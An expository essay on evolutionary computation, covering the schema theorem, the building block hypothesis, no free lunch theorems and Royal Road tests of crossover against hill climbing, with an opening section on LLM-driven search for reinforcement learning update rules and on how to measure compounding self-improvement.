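# Building Blocks in Evolutionary Computation and the Prospects of Search-Driven Self-Improvement

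## Evolutionary search and what it would take for its gains to compound

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a set of candidate solutions, scores each one, drops most of the poor ones, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest. Several people developed the idea independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg used it to tune the shape of airfoils, and Lawrence Fogel and colleagues evolved small state machines. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted to study adaptation itself, and his version, the genetic algorithm, became the best known. Holland proposed that it works by finding good partial solutions and combining them, an explanation researchers have disputed ever since.

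The candidates can themselves be learning programs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) searches for new update rules in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. An update rule is the code that turns experience into changes in the program's parameters. A language model rewrites one part of an existing rule or merges two rules into one. The system then uses each new rule to train controllers from scratch on five standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Rules that train better controllers are more likely to become parents of further rules.

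If this search finds a better rule, that rule may help produce further improvements, or the search may stall once it has tried the worthwhile combinations of what its designers put in. The set-up gives some reason to expect either outcome. A good new rule joins the population, so later rules can reuse its code. But the rule is used only to train controllers for carts and landers, not the language model that writes the variants, so that model is the same in the tenth generation as in the first.

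### One turn of the loop

Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, works through one generation by hand on eight-bit strings. The evaluator, which scores the candidates, counts the ones in each string, so the best string is 11111111, with a score (its fitness) of 8. This problem doesn't require a search, but it is simple enough for a reader to check every step. The population is four random strings, while a real run would have between 50 and 1,000.

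| String | Bits | Fitness | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

The program first selects four parents at random, as if spinning a roulette wheel whose slices are proportional to each string's fitness. A string's expected number of copies is its fitness divided by the average fitness. In Mitchell's example, the average is 12/4 = 3, and the program draws B and D, then B and C, and by chance never draws A.

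The next step is crossover, also called recombination, which makes new candidates from parts of two or more old ones. Each pair of parents has a 0.7 probability of swapping tails at a random point. B and D swap after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not swap, so they are copied unchanged. The last step is mutation, in which each bit flips with probability 0.001. Two bits flip in the example, far more than expected for 32 bits at that rate. 10110100 becomes 10110000, and the copy of B becomes 01101110. The new population scores 3, 5, 1 and 5. Its average has risen from 3 to 3.5, although the best string was lost. A typical run repeats the whole process for 50 to 500 generations or more.

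The rise came entirely from selection. Replacing A with a second copy of B raises the total from 12 to 16. Crossover leaves the total unchanged, because swapping tails only moves 1s between strings, and the two mutations then lower it by one point each. But crossover can combine 1s from several strings into one. B has a 0 in fourth place where D has a 1. If B and D swap tails after the fourth bit, one child is 00111110, with a fitness of 5. If that child and B then swap tails after the third bit, one result is 11111110, with a fitness of 7, better than anything in the starting population. The first child scored worse than B, and a stricter selection rule might have discarded it. Researchers call such an intermediate result a stepping stone.

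Combining the strings can raise the score to 7 but no higher, because all four starting strings end in 0 and swaps can't produce one that ends in 1. The last point has to come from mutation, which at Mitchell's rate flips the final bit of some string in a population of four about once in 250 generations.

### What a search can find at all

The loop has access to the problem only through the evaluator and the encoding, which fixes what the bits mean. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that has to get from the entrance of a room to its exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 is backward, 01 left, 10 forward, 11 right), so a candidate is a string of 200 bits, and its fitness depends on how close to the exit the robot ends up. There are about 10<sup>60</sup> such strings. A fixed list of moves cannot include conditions, so none of these strings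 describes a robot that turns left only when a wall blocks its way, and a longer run will not find one.

When the candidates are formulas or programs, a search's primitives are the elementary pieces it starts with, and its search space is the set of all candidates that the encoding and primitives can express. For example, a search might look for a formula that matches x² + x + 1, with an evaluator that adds up the errors at 21 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. If the primitives are x, 1 and addition, every formula it can build reduces to ax + b, with a and b whole numbers. The best of these is x + 1, with a total error of 7.7, and the search will soon find it and stay there. Adding multiplication to the primitives puts the exact answer, x·x + x + 1, a few symbols away. Subtraction and division would widen the space again, but the exponential function would still lie outside it, and the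 search could only approximate it. When the score stops improving, it doesn't show whether the search is poor or a primitive is missing.

Many recent systems search over code in a general programming language, which can express any computation. The obstacle is then the distance to the desired program, not missing symbols. (Mitchell's definition of a search space includes some notion of distance between candidates.) With only x and multiplication, writing x⁸ as a single formula takes seven multiplications, but a search that has already found "square" and stored it as a part needs only three nested calls. The stored part doesn't let the search express anything new, but it brings some formulas much nearer. Whether a search can keep such a part depends on its design. *PACE* (2026) points out that in standard genetic programming, which evolves programs, components are either specified by people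 beforehand or contained in one evolving program. The system in that paper instead generates callable functions during the search and keeps them separate from the programs they first appeared in.

### Three grades of compounding

A search's gains can compound in a weak sense or in stronger ones, and evidence for the weak sense does not establish the stronger ones.

The weakest grade is accumulation, in which the search builds later gains from earlier finds. The test for it is to remove the earlier finds and measure how much work a later gain takes without them. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls a long run of accumulation "cumulative deepening" and gives a simple example. The task at stage n is to say whether the first n bits of a string contain an odd or an even number of ones. This takes n + 1 steps from scratch, but only two for a machine that has kept the previous answer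 and its place on the tape. Over a hundred stages, the total is 200 steps instead of 5,150. Each new result is harder to reach from the original starting point but still takes only two steps from the latest one, even though the procedure itself has not improved.

The second grade is an improved improver. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and write one round of improvement as

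$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}),$$

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ the feedback and 𝓘 the improver. Accumulation needs only X to change. The second grade needs 𝓘 to change for the better, so that an equal budget yields more. A rising score cannot show this, since, as Liu and colleagues stress, a fixed procedure can go on turning out better agents. The test is a race between the old improver and the new one from the same starting point. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) applies it to strict recursive self-improvement: the changed process must make the next improvement better than a frozen copy of the old process does.

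Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, require more before calling a gain recursive. First, the knowledge an improver retains from earlier repairs must make it better at handling new failures than it is without that knowledge. Second, the improver must use the knowledge to revise itself, and the revised improver must outperform both its parent and a revision of the same parent proposed without the knowledge. Without that last comparison, an improver that would have revised itself just as well with no experience would pass. A gain also doesn't count if a human designer learns from each round and edits the improver by hand, because it is then the designer's expertise that has compounded.

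Acceleration is the third grade: successive gains of equal size come faster because of the earlier gains. The evidence would be a record of what each gain cost, with the costs falling. An improved improver need not produce such a record, because the remaining gains may get harder faster than the improver gets better. Say a gain took 100 hours, the next is twice as hard, and the new improver does any given job in 80% of the old one's time. The next gain takes 160 hours. The old improver would have needed 200, so the second grade holds and the third fails. Sunehag gives the exact condition. Let D<sub>t</sub> be the work that achievement t would take from the original starting point and Δ<sub>t</sub> the part of it that inherited results save. The next achievement costs less than the current one only when

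$$\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t > D_{t+1} - D_t.$$

In the odd-or-even example both sides equal 1, which is why the cost stays at two steps.

Faster progress in calendar time is poor evidence of acceleration. Sunehag notes that more contributors, more machines and better sharing of results can speed up progress even while each comparable advance takes more total work. To compare equal gains, Sunehag measures each step against the system that produced it, because a fixed level of performance may become easier to reach without the next comparable step beyond it becoming any easier. If work comes in whole steps and the first gain took w steps, the work needed for a gain of that size can fall at most w − 1 times. A longer run of acceleration has to move on to larger gains or change the information allowed as input.

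### What people usually supply

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists "preparatory steps" that the human user must complete before a run can start, beginning with choosing the inputs, constants and functions that make up the programs. More generally, people tend to supply four things, which the table lists for Mitchell's bit strings and for the search by Sygkounas and colleagues.

| Ingredient | Eight-bit strings | Update rules for reinforcement learning |
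|---|---|---|
| Primitives | 0 and 1, in eight places | Code for a training rule; the controller's basic architecture, the optimiser and the training loop stay fixed |
| Variation operator | Tail swaps and bit flips | GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus, which rewrites one component (65% of the time) or merges two parents (35%) |
| Evaluator | Number of ones | Best return reached in training, rescaled and averaged over tasks |
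| Choice of problem | Fill the string with ones | Five simulated control tasks |

The last two rows, feedback and environment, are nearly the same for the bit strings, but Liu and colleagues have good reason to separate them. A system might invent its own tasks while a test written by people still scores the results, or it might learn to judge results on tasks that people picked.

The four also differ in how much prior knowledge they bring in. A bit flip brings none. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human code, including textbook learning algorithms, so a good variant from it may owe more to that training than to the evolution around it. Sygkounas and colleagues took some account of this by forbidding several of the field's standard mechanisms during the search, such as training a value estimate towards targets built from other value estimates, to see whether unfamiliar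 rules would appear. However, the ban itself supplied human knowledge about where to look. A claim that a search compounds its own gains therefore depends on which of the four the system was given and which, if any, it made or improved itself.

Holland's question is whether evolutionary search succeeds because it finds building blocks, small parts of a solution that raise fitness and combine with other such parts, or whether selection and mutation would do as well without them. Another question is whether a search that has used up the parts it started with can make new ones, and eventually make the procedure that improves it. Agents that rewrite their own code are the most direct attempt at this so far.

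Selection acts only on the score, so it favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the designers intended it. In the search for update rules, the score for each training run is the controller's best result at any point in that run. A rule whose controller peaks once and then collapses therefore gets the same score as a rule whose controller reaches the same result and maintains it.

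## The schema theorem and the building block hypothesis, 1975 to 1997

Holland's account of why genetic algorithms work combines a theorem about what selection does to the patterns in a population with a hypothesis about how crossover builds better solutions out of those patterns. The theorem takes a few lines to prove, but nobody has derived the hypothesis from it. Much of the field nevertheless treated the matter as settled through the 1980s.

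Holland set out the argument in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He described adaptation as a process that samples a set of possible structures and concentrates the samples in subsets with increasingly high average fitness. Each structure belongs to many subsets, so testing one structure also partly tests every subset it belongs to. In *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis*, Burjorjee (2008) traces the history and complains that Holland mixed speculation with deduction and seldom marked which was which. Burjorjee had also noted in *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) that the book lacked experiments to support its central claim.

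Holland's students ran the experiments and found that genetic algorithms typically beat random search. People then took the algorithm's success as evidence for the building block hypothesis. In an influential 1989 textbook, David Goldberg pointed to the range of problems that genetic algorithms had solved and concluded that the hypothesis "has held up in many different problem domains". But those successes showed only that the algorithm worked, and they were also consistent with other explanations of why.

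### What the theorem counts

A schema is a template that fixes some positions of a string and leaves the others free. Its order is the number of fixed positions, and its defining length is the distance from the first fixed position to the last. The schema `1**0****` has order 2 and defining length 3. Mitchell's string B, 11101110, matches it and 255 other schemas, because a matching schema can either fix each of B's eight bits or leave it free.

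The fitness of a schema H, written f(H), is the average score of the strings in the current population that match it. Strings B, C and D match `**1*****` and score 6, 1 and 3, so the schema's fitness is 3.33, compared with a population average of 3.

The theorem follows in three steps, which Stillwell (2001), in *Studies in Evolutionary Algorithms*, goes through in detail. Selection gives B, C and D an expected 2, 0.33 and 1 copies, or 3.33 in all. In general, if m(H) strings match a schema, selection gives it an expected m(H) · f(H)/f<sub>mean</sub> copies. Crossover may then cut through the schema. A string of length l has l − 1 places to cut, and d of them lie within the schema's defining length d, so this happens with probability p<sub>c</sub> · d/(l − 1), where p<sub>c</sub> is the chance that two parents cross at all. Last, mutation flips at least one of the o fixed bits with probability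 at most o · p<sub>m</sub>. Subtracting both losses gives

$$E[m(H,t+1)] \;\ge\; m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H,t)}{f_{\text{mean}}(t)}\left[1 - p_c\frac{d}{l-1} - o\,p_m\right].$$

Suppose ten 20-bit strings in the population match a schema of order 3 whose fitness is 1.2 times the average. Mitchell's rates are p<sub>c</sub> = 0.7 for crossover and p<sub>m</sub> = 0.001 for mutation. Selection alone would give 12 copies. If the three fixed bits are neighbours, the defining length is 2 and the theorem's lower bound is 12 × (1 − 0.074 − 0.003), or about 11.1 copies. If the defining length is 18, the bound is only about 4.0. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees growth only up to a defining length of 4. This is the basis for the usual summary that short, low-order schemas of above-average fitness spread exponentially.

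The true figure for the long schema could be well above 4.0, because the bound treats every cut through a schema as a loss. The schema survives a cut if the other parent supplies the same bits. Crossover can also create new schemas. In Mitchell's population no string matches `1111****`, so the bound for it is zero copies, yet B and D produce one, 11110100, if they swap tails after the third bit. The theorem includes crossover only as a source of damage, although it is often used to explain the power of crossover.

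The word "exponentially" also needs care, because a schema's fitness ratio changes from one generation to the next. At a steady ratio of 1.2, the short schema would grow from 10 copies to about 28 in ten generations. In Mitchell's first generation, only B matches `1*******`, so the schema has a fitness of 6, twice the average. One generation later, the only match is 10110000, with a score of 3, which puts the schema below the new average of 3.5. The evaluator hasn't changed, but the 1 in the first position now appears with different bits. Wright, Vose and Rowe point out in *Implicit Parallelism* that a schema's fitness depends on the whole population, so anyone applying the theorem over several generations has to track every string.

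### Two versions of the hypothesis

Predicting how existing schemas spread, even perfectly, would not explain how new and better ones arise. The building block hypothesis is meant to explain this. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014) describes a building block as a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness, and says that good genetic algorithms combine building blocks to form better solutions. The combinations then serve as larger blocks, and so on up to a complete solution.

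That version is hard to test. Stillwell observes that if the best string was not in the initial population, crossover or mutation must have made it from strings that were, and one can always call the inherited pieces building blocks. John Grefenstette noticed in 1993 that researchers stated the hypothesis loosely but relied on a much stricter version, which he called the static building block hypothesis. Under this version, among schemas that fix the same few positions, the population should converge on the one with the highest average fitness. That average covers every possible string that matches the schema, including strings not in the population. A problem should therefore be easy if the schemas with the highest averages lead to the optimum, and hard if they lead away from it.

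Grefenstette found a counterexample in each direction. In one, each string encodes two numbers between 0 and 1, using ten bits for each. A large first number raises the score almost everywhere, but when the second number is at least 0.995, a small first number is better, and the optimum is (0, 1). The static averages are therefore higher for a large first number, although the optimum has a small one. A standard genetic algorithm still solves the problem, because the second number affects the score more and converges first. After that, the strings in the population with a small first number score higher.

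In the other problem the score is x², except at x = 0, where it is 2,048. Only one of the 1,024 strings encodes zero, but its score raises the average of `0*********` to just over 4, while `1*********` averages less than 1. Every other static comparison also favours the optimum. A population that doesn't contain that string is selected only on x² and evolves towards x = 1. The static hypothesis is therefore false as a general rule, and White, who defends schema theory, agrees that it is "far too strong".

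### Implicit parallelism

Holland's claim that evaluating one string tests many schemas became known as implicit parallelism. He estimated that a population of n strings usefully processes on the order of n³ schemas per generation, so evaluating 100 strings would usefully process about a million schemas. According to White, the estimate applies when n is between 64 and 2<sup>20</sup> and the strings have at least 64 bits.

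Holland also argued that the algorithm allocates its trials well. He compared it to a gambler at a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays better. The gambler has to keep testing both arms while putting most of the money on the better one. Holland calculated that the best plan gives exponentially more pulls to the arm that looks better so far. Above-average schemas also gain copies exponentially, so he concluded that a genetic algorithm divides its trials among a vast number of schemas nearly as well as possible.

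Stillwell collects the objections. Holland compared only plans that test both arms equally and then switch permanently to the one that seems better. A schema's average score drifts as the population changes, unlike the fixed payoffs of a slot machine. Schemas also overlap, so one string's score affects the estimates for several schemas, whereas pulling one arm gives no information about the other. For example, B's score of 6 counts in favour of `11*0****`, whose fitness is twice the average, even though the 0 in that schema costs a point.

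The overlap between schemas undoes the claim of extra efficiency. Four evaluations produce four numbers, and sorting them into hundreds of overlapping averages doesn't add information. Wright and colleagues call it misguided to think that genetic algorithms gain "processing leverage" from schemas. They prove a narrower result and propose to give it the old name. One can work out what crossover and mutation do to any chosen set of positions while ignoring all the other positions, and this holds for every set at the same time. The result fails under fitness-proportional selection, except where all the strings in each schema have the same fitness.

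### Whether fit parents have fit offspring

Mitchell's problem scores each of 256 strings by its number of ones. Suppose we shuffle these scores at random among the strings. The schema theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on which string has which score, but the search becomes ineffective. In the original problem, two parents that score 6 have children that average 6, because swapping tails only moves ones between the strings. After the shuffle, a new child's expected score is about 4, the average for all strings, however good its parents are.

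The shuffle illustrates an objection that the researcher Nicholas Radcliffe had raised in 1992, and that Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, turned into mathematics. Altenberg starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970 for population biology. Let F be any property of a string that one can measure, and let φ(j, k) be its average among the offspring of parents j and k. With w for fitness, the population average of F in the next generation is

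$$\bar F' = \bar\phi + \mathrm{Cov}\!\left[\phi(j,k),\ \frac{w(j)\,w(k)}{\bar w^{2}}\right],$$

where the first term is what reproduction without selection would give. The covariance is positive if fitter parents have offspring with more of the property.

If F is 1 for strings that match a schema and 0 for the rest, its average is the schema's frequency, and the schema theorem follows. If F is instead 1 for strings that score above some threshold, its average is the share of the population above that threshold, which is what a user of the algorithm cares about. The two choices give different covariances, and neither determines the other. In Altenberg's example, one string, the needle, scores high and all others score equally low. Once a population contains the needle, short schemas that match it spread as the theorem requires, but most of the new strings that crossover makes from them still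 score low.

A genetic algorithm can beat random search only if its variation operator turns good parents into good offspring more often than chance would. Altenberg concludes that the operator must somehow embody knowledge of the problem, whether or not anyone put it there deliberately. For example, swapping the tails of two bit strings works well when fitness is the number of ones, because a bit contributes the same amount to fitness whichever string it ends up in.

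Schemas return in Altenberg's analysis when the operator is crossover. Each cut divides a string into two complementary schemas, and the share of high scorers tends to rise if pairs of fit schemas combine into fit strings. Altenberg calls this the "missing" schema theorem, and it comes closest to a precise building block hypothesis. Its schemas aren't quite the same as Holland's, however. With single-point crossover, the theorem involves only schemas that fix every position on one side of a cut and none on the other. For eight-bit strings, that is 508 out of 6,305 schemas, and most of the 508 are of high order.

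### How much the hypothesis has to assume

Thornton (1999), in *The Building Block Fallacy*, argues that the theorem and the hypothesis contradict each other, because the theorem protects short schemas while the hypothesis needs blocks that keep getting longer. For strings of 100 bits whose scores range from 80 to 120 around an average of 100, Thornton puts the longest defining length at which a schema can still spread at just under 20, though the formula gives just under 17. If blocks start at length 1 and double each time two of them join, the fifth join produces a block of length 32, which exceeds both limits. The theorem also works best when a schema's value does not depend on the rest of the string. Thornton thinks the hypothesis requires the opposite, because otherwise there would be no building process beyond ordinary selection.

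Neither half of Thornton's argument is decisive. The limit on length comes from a bound that ignores everything crossover repairs or creates. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (Stephens and Waelbroeck, 1997) replaces the bound with an exact equation and shows how fit schemas arise from smaller fit ones, with no general preference for short schemas. *Schemata as Building Blocks*, by Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, reports that large schemas tend to do better where crossover rebuilds schemas faster than it breaks them. As for dependence, each 1 in Mitchell's problem is worth one point whatever the other bits are, and crossover still combines 1s from different parents into a string that scores 7. Thornton's argument does still show that the theorem cannot support claims about the later stages of assembly.

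In 2008, Burjorjee objected to what the building block hypothesis assumes about problems. For blocks to build up level by level, short schemas of above-average fitness must be plentiful, and combinations of good blocks must often be better than their parts and rarely worse. Burjorjee considers these assumptions "unacceptably strong", because people choose encodings ad hoc for problems they barely understand, and far more problems would violate the assumptions than satisfy them. I find the demand to state the assumptions more persuasive than the argument about how many problems violate them.

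The problems people choose to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems, and an engineer who encodes each component of a design in its own stretch of the string may satisfy both assumptions without intending to.

Goldberg defended the building block hypothesis in 2002 by writing that aeroplanes fly without a formal proof of flight, and that it is absurd to hold genetic algorithms to a higher standard. Holland argued in 2000 that building blocks are everywhere, giving the example of the internal combustion engine, whose inventors combined gears, sparking devices and other parts that already existed. White defends the hypothesis more modestly, calling it "sufficiently vague that it has potentially true interpretations" and saying that someone should model the algorithm as a dynamical system to settle the question.

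White is right that the weak version survives the failure of the static one, but it survives largely because it rules out so little. Goldberg's aeroplane example shows that an algorithm can be useful without a proof, but few critics denied that, and their objection was to the explanation of how the algorithm works. Holland's engine example shows that people invent by recombining parts, but whether crossover on bit strings does anything similar remains an open question. Burjorjee observes that after experiments in the early 1990s went badly for the simple genetic algorithm, researchers stopped treating hierarchical assembly as a description of what the algorithm does, started treating it as a standard the algorithm ought to meet, and began to design new algorithms that would meet it.

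### No free lunch

The shuffled table is one problem where good parents don't help. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that no search method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Three strings that each score 0 or 1 have eight possible score tables. If a search tests the first string and finds a 1, four tables remain. Each of the other two strings scores 1 in two of those four, so it makes no difference which string the search tests next. The same holds at every later step and for any number of strings. If all tables are equally likely, the scores already seen give no information about the scores to come.

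The no free lunch theorem applies when the sets of candidates and possible scores are both finite, as they always are on a digital computer. It compares search methods after the same number of distinct evaluations, so repeated tests of a candidate don't count. Performance depends only on the scores found, not on running time, and is averaged over every possible table of scores with equal weight. Under those conditions, a method that climbs towards better scores does no better on average than random search or a method that descends towards worse scores. This is true of randomised methods too. The result also holds for some narrower averages, including the average over all shuffles of a single table, and therefore applies to the shuffled version of Mitchell's problem.

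For eight-bit strings with scores from 0 to 8, there are 9<sup>256</sup> possible tables, or about 10<sup>244</sup>. Almost all of them have no pattern, and Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are not spread evenly over such a set. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that all methods are equally good in practice. When the score is the number of ones, a program that flips each bit in turn and keeps the improvements needs at most nine evaluations to find the best string, while random search without repeats needs 128.5 on average. Even when averages over all tables are equal, one method can beat another badly on a few problems and lose to it slightly on many.

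The theorem does rule out a general guarantee for search without prior knowledge. Wolpert and Macready show that a problem's structure can justify the choice of a search method only if that structure is known and the choice reflects it. Otherwise, a good result depends on the method happening to suit the problem. This agrees with Altenberg's conclusion about variation operators. For building blocks, it means that crossover can be expected to work well only on problems whose parts combine in the way that crossover combines them.

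Wolpert and Macready's no free lunch theorems also apply to a search that improves its own procedure. Wolpert and Macready define an algorithm as any rule that uses the candidates tested so far, and their scores, to choose the next candidate. A program that revises its methods during a run still fits this definition. What it learns from one problem can improve its performance on the next only if the two problems have something in common.

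## Tests of crossover against simple hill climbing, 1992 to 1998

If crossover helps only on problems whose parts combine in the way crossover combines them, the natural test is a problem built from such parts. Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed several, which they called Royal Road functions. Hill climbing, which keeps a single string and alters it a little at a time, did better on these functions than they expected. The genetic algorithm did not move straight to the best string, although they had chosen the name because they expected it to.

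### The Royal Road

R1, a simple member of the family, scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight neighbouring bits. Each block of all ones adds 8 points to the score, and any other block adds nothing. The best string scores 64, while a string with seven ones in every block scores 0.

Each complete block is a short schema that raises fitness. Only 7 of the 63 possible crossover points fall inside a given block, and two parents with different complete blocks can pass both to one child. A climber that flips one bit at a time gains no fitness from the first seven correct bits of a block.

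The first experiment, reported in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992), seemed to give the expected result. It used a version of the problem with bonuses for completing neighbouring pairs of blocks, each half of the string and the whole string. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string, compared with 1,022 without crossover. The hill climber never found it in 256,000 evaluations, and its highest score was 38% of the maximum.

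Other hill climbers produced different results. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, ran three of them on R1, 200 times each. They counted evaluations because scoring candidates takes most of the computing time in almost all applications.

| Method | Rule for changing the string | Average evaluations to the best string |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
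| Steepest-ascent climber | Try all 64 flips, take the best if it raises the score | Never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent climber | Try flips from left to right, take any that raises the score | Never within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation climber | Flip a random bit, keep the result unless the score falls | 6,179 |

The random-mutation climber differs from the other two mainly in accepting flips that leave the score unchanged. On R1 a flip raises the score only if it completes a block, so a climber that accepts only improvements can finish a block only if at least seven of its eight bits were right at the start. The probability of this is 9/256 for a random block, and about one in 400 billion for all eight blocks of a random string. A run of 256,000 evaluations allows at most about 4,000 fresh starts.

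The random-mutation climber accepts any flip inside an unfinished block, because the score stays the same. The block's bits drift until all eight happen to be ones. After that, the climber rejects any flip in the block, because it would lower the score by 8 points. The climber therefore accumulates finished blocks one by one without a population or crossover.

### Hitchhiking

The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of hitchhiking, which in biology means that a useless or harmful gene variant spreads because it sits near a useful one. To see how this happens in a smaller problem, suppose strings have eight bits in two blocks of four, each complete block is worth 4 points, and the population is as follows.

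| String | First block | Second block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1111 | 0010 | 4 |
| Q | 0101 | 1101 | 0 |
| R | 0010 | 1011 | 0 |
| S | 1001 | 0110 | 0 |

Two crossovers could solve this problem. If Q and R swap tails after the sixth bit, one child is 01011111, which has a complete second block. If that child and P then swap tails after the fourth bit, the result is 11111111.

But selection happens before crossover. Only P has any points, so under fitness-proportional selection all four parents are copies of P. The three 0s in P's second block have spread through the population because they were on the same string as a good first block. Crossover between identical strings changes nothing, so mutation has to supply the three missing 1s, and the score doesn't rise until all three are present.

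Real runs take longer to reach this state. In the 1992 experiment, no string was expected to get more than 1.5 copies per generation, but a string that kept up that rate would still have more than a hundred copies after 12 generations, in a population of 128. While other strings survive, crossover can separate a block from its hitchhikers, but only if the cut falls between them. Of the seven possible cuts in the small example, one separates the first block from the fifth bit, and four separate it from the eighth. Hitchhiking on R1 also did the most damage close to a block that was already complete.

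Hitchhiking also explains an unexpected result from 1992. When Mitchell and colleagues removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, the average time to the best string fell from 590 generations to 427. They had expected the search to get worse, because they thought of these partial combinations as stepping stones. With the bonus, a neighbouring pair of complete blocks scored 32, while a single block elsewhere scored 8. Strings with the pair took over the population within a few generations, and the share with other complete blocks dropped, sometimes to zero. The search then had to find those blocks again.

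### How fast a genetic algorithm could be

Mitchell and colleagues next worked out how long the random-mutation climber should take on N blocks of K bits. For a single block of eight bits, the expected time is 301.2 evaluations. Independent random guessing would take 2<sup>8</sup> = 256, and the climber is a little slower because each string differs from the last by only one bit.

With eight blocks, the first to be completed also takes about 301 evaluations. After that, one flip in eight lands in the finished block and is wasted. By the time only one block is left, seven flips in eight are wasted, so the last block takes about 2,410 evaluations. The sum over all eight is 6,549, close to the measured average. For longer blocks the time for a single block gets closer to 2<sup>K</sup>, which gives the approximation

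$$E_{\text{climber}} \approx 2^K N(\ln N + \gamma),$$

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For K = N = 8 it comes to about 5,440.

They compared this with an idealized genetic algorithm, which is told the desired blocks in advance. At each step it draws a completely new random string and checks it for blocks not yet found. It saves the first string that contains one, and splices any later finds into the saved string at once. Every evaluation gives each missing block a fresh 1 in 256 chance, so the last block takes only 256 evaluations on average. The total is

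$$E_{\text{ideal}} \approx 2^K(\ln N + \gamma),$$

or about 680 for R1. This is N times faster than the climber, and about 90 times faster than the real genetic algorithm.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the speed mainly to implicit parallelism, since each new string tests all eight blocks at once. But the idealized algorithm can use those tests only because it knows the blocks beforehand. An ordinary evaluator returns one number without identifying the positions that contributed to it. Given the same information, a program with a single string would be just as fast. It could keep the finished blocks and redraw all the other bits at every step, which gives each missing block the same 1 in 256 chance of appearing. That program has no population and no second parent, so the eightfold advantage measures the benefit of knowing the blocks. Mitchell and Forrest point out in *Fitness Landscapes*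 that anyone with this knowledge would already have the solution and no reason to run a genetic algorithm.

### Changing the problem

R1 is a small problem, so a defender of crossover can fairly object to drawing much from it. Even the idealized algorithm gains only a factor of N, which is 8 here, and an ordinary genetic algorithm can lose more than that to hitchhiking. Mitchell and colleagues listed what a real genetic algorithm would need to come near the ideal. The population must be large enough, and selection gentle enough, that no position settles on one value across most strings. Selection must also be strong enough to preserve the blocks already found, and crossover frequent enough to join them soon. These demands conflict. More mutation, for example, maintains variety but also breaks finished blocks.

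They then changed both the problem and the algorithm. In the new version of the problem, R4, strings have 128 bits and the score depends only on the largest group of neighbouring completed blocks, rising by 0.2 each time that group doubles. These small increases weaken selection, which reduces hitchhiking. They also raised the population to 500. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and the random-mutation climber took about equally long to complete one block, but the genetic algorithm completed pairs and groups of four much faster, and it completed groups of four about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

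R4's scoring also removes the climber's main advantage on R1. A second complete block elsewhere in the string adds nothing to the score, so the climber accepts flips that destroy it. A population can keep the two blocks in different strings until crossover joins them, which is close to what Holland described. The result supports the building block hypothesis on a problem whose designers chose the scores with hitchhiking in mind.

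Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, kept the 64-bit problem but tried to make it harder for climbers. Each complete block adds 1 point, but certain 1s just outside it subtract 0.1 each. Completing the neighbouring block more than makes up for these losses, but a climber that flips one bit at a time must first lower its score, so it gets stuck at these potholes if it never accepts a loss. The genetic algorithm found the best string in 48 of 50 runs, after 65,063 evaluations on average, while the random-mutation climber never found it. When Belding let the climber accept losses of up to 0.1, it found the best string in all 50 runs, after 6,244 evaluations on average.

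Belding built the depth of the potholes into the modified climber and didn't offer it as a general method. The original climber also has a built-in assumption, that the depth is zero. As in 1992, a problem that one hill climber failed on was easy for another, so a genetic algorithm's win over a single climber is weak evidence about hill climbing in general.

### Crossover with a random partner

Crossover passes material from one selected parent to another, and it also changes many bits of a string in one step. The second effect is a large mutation, or macromutation, and could help even if the other parent had nothing useful to contribute. Jones (1995), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, a doctoral thesis written under Forrest, introduced the "headless chicken" test to separate the two effects. The test replaces one of the selected parents with a random string, leaves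 the mechanics of crossover unchanged, and compares the results with those of real crossover.

On Mitchell's problem of counting ones, two parents that each score 6 produce children that average 6. If a random partner replaces one of the parents, the children's average falls to 5. Real crossover therefore does better on this problem than crossover with a random partner, but the advantage disappears if the scores are shuffled at random.

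If ordinary crossover clearly outperforms crossover with a random partner, the population holds information that crossover can usefully transfer between strings. If the random partner works as well or better, the gains come from making big changes. In that case, Jones concluded in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, a simpler method with no population might match or beat the genetic algorithm. Each result applies only to the problem tested.

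Neither a win nor a tie for real crossover settles the building block hypothesis. Real crossover wins at counting ones, even though each bit there contributes separately and there are no larger blocks to assemble. A tie could also occur on a problem with many good blocks, if hitchhiking has already made the strings so alike that crossing with a selected partner introduces nothing new.

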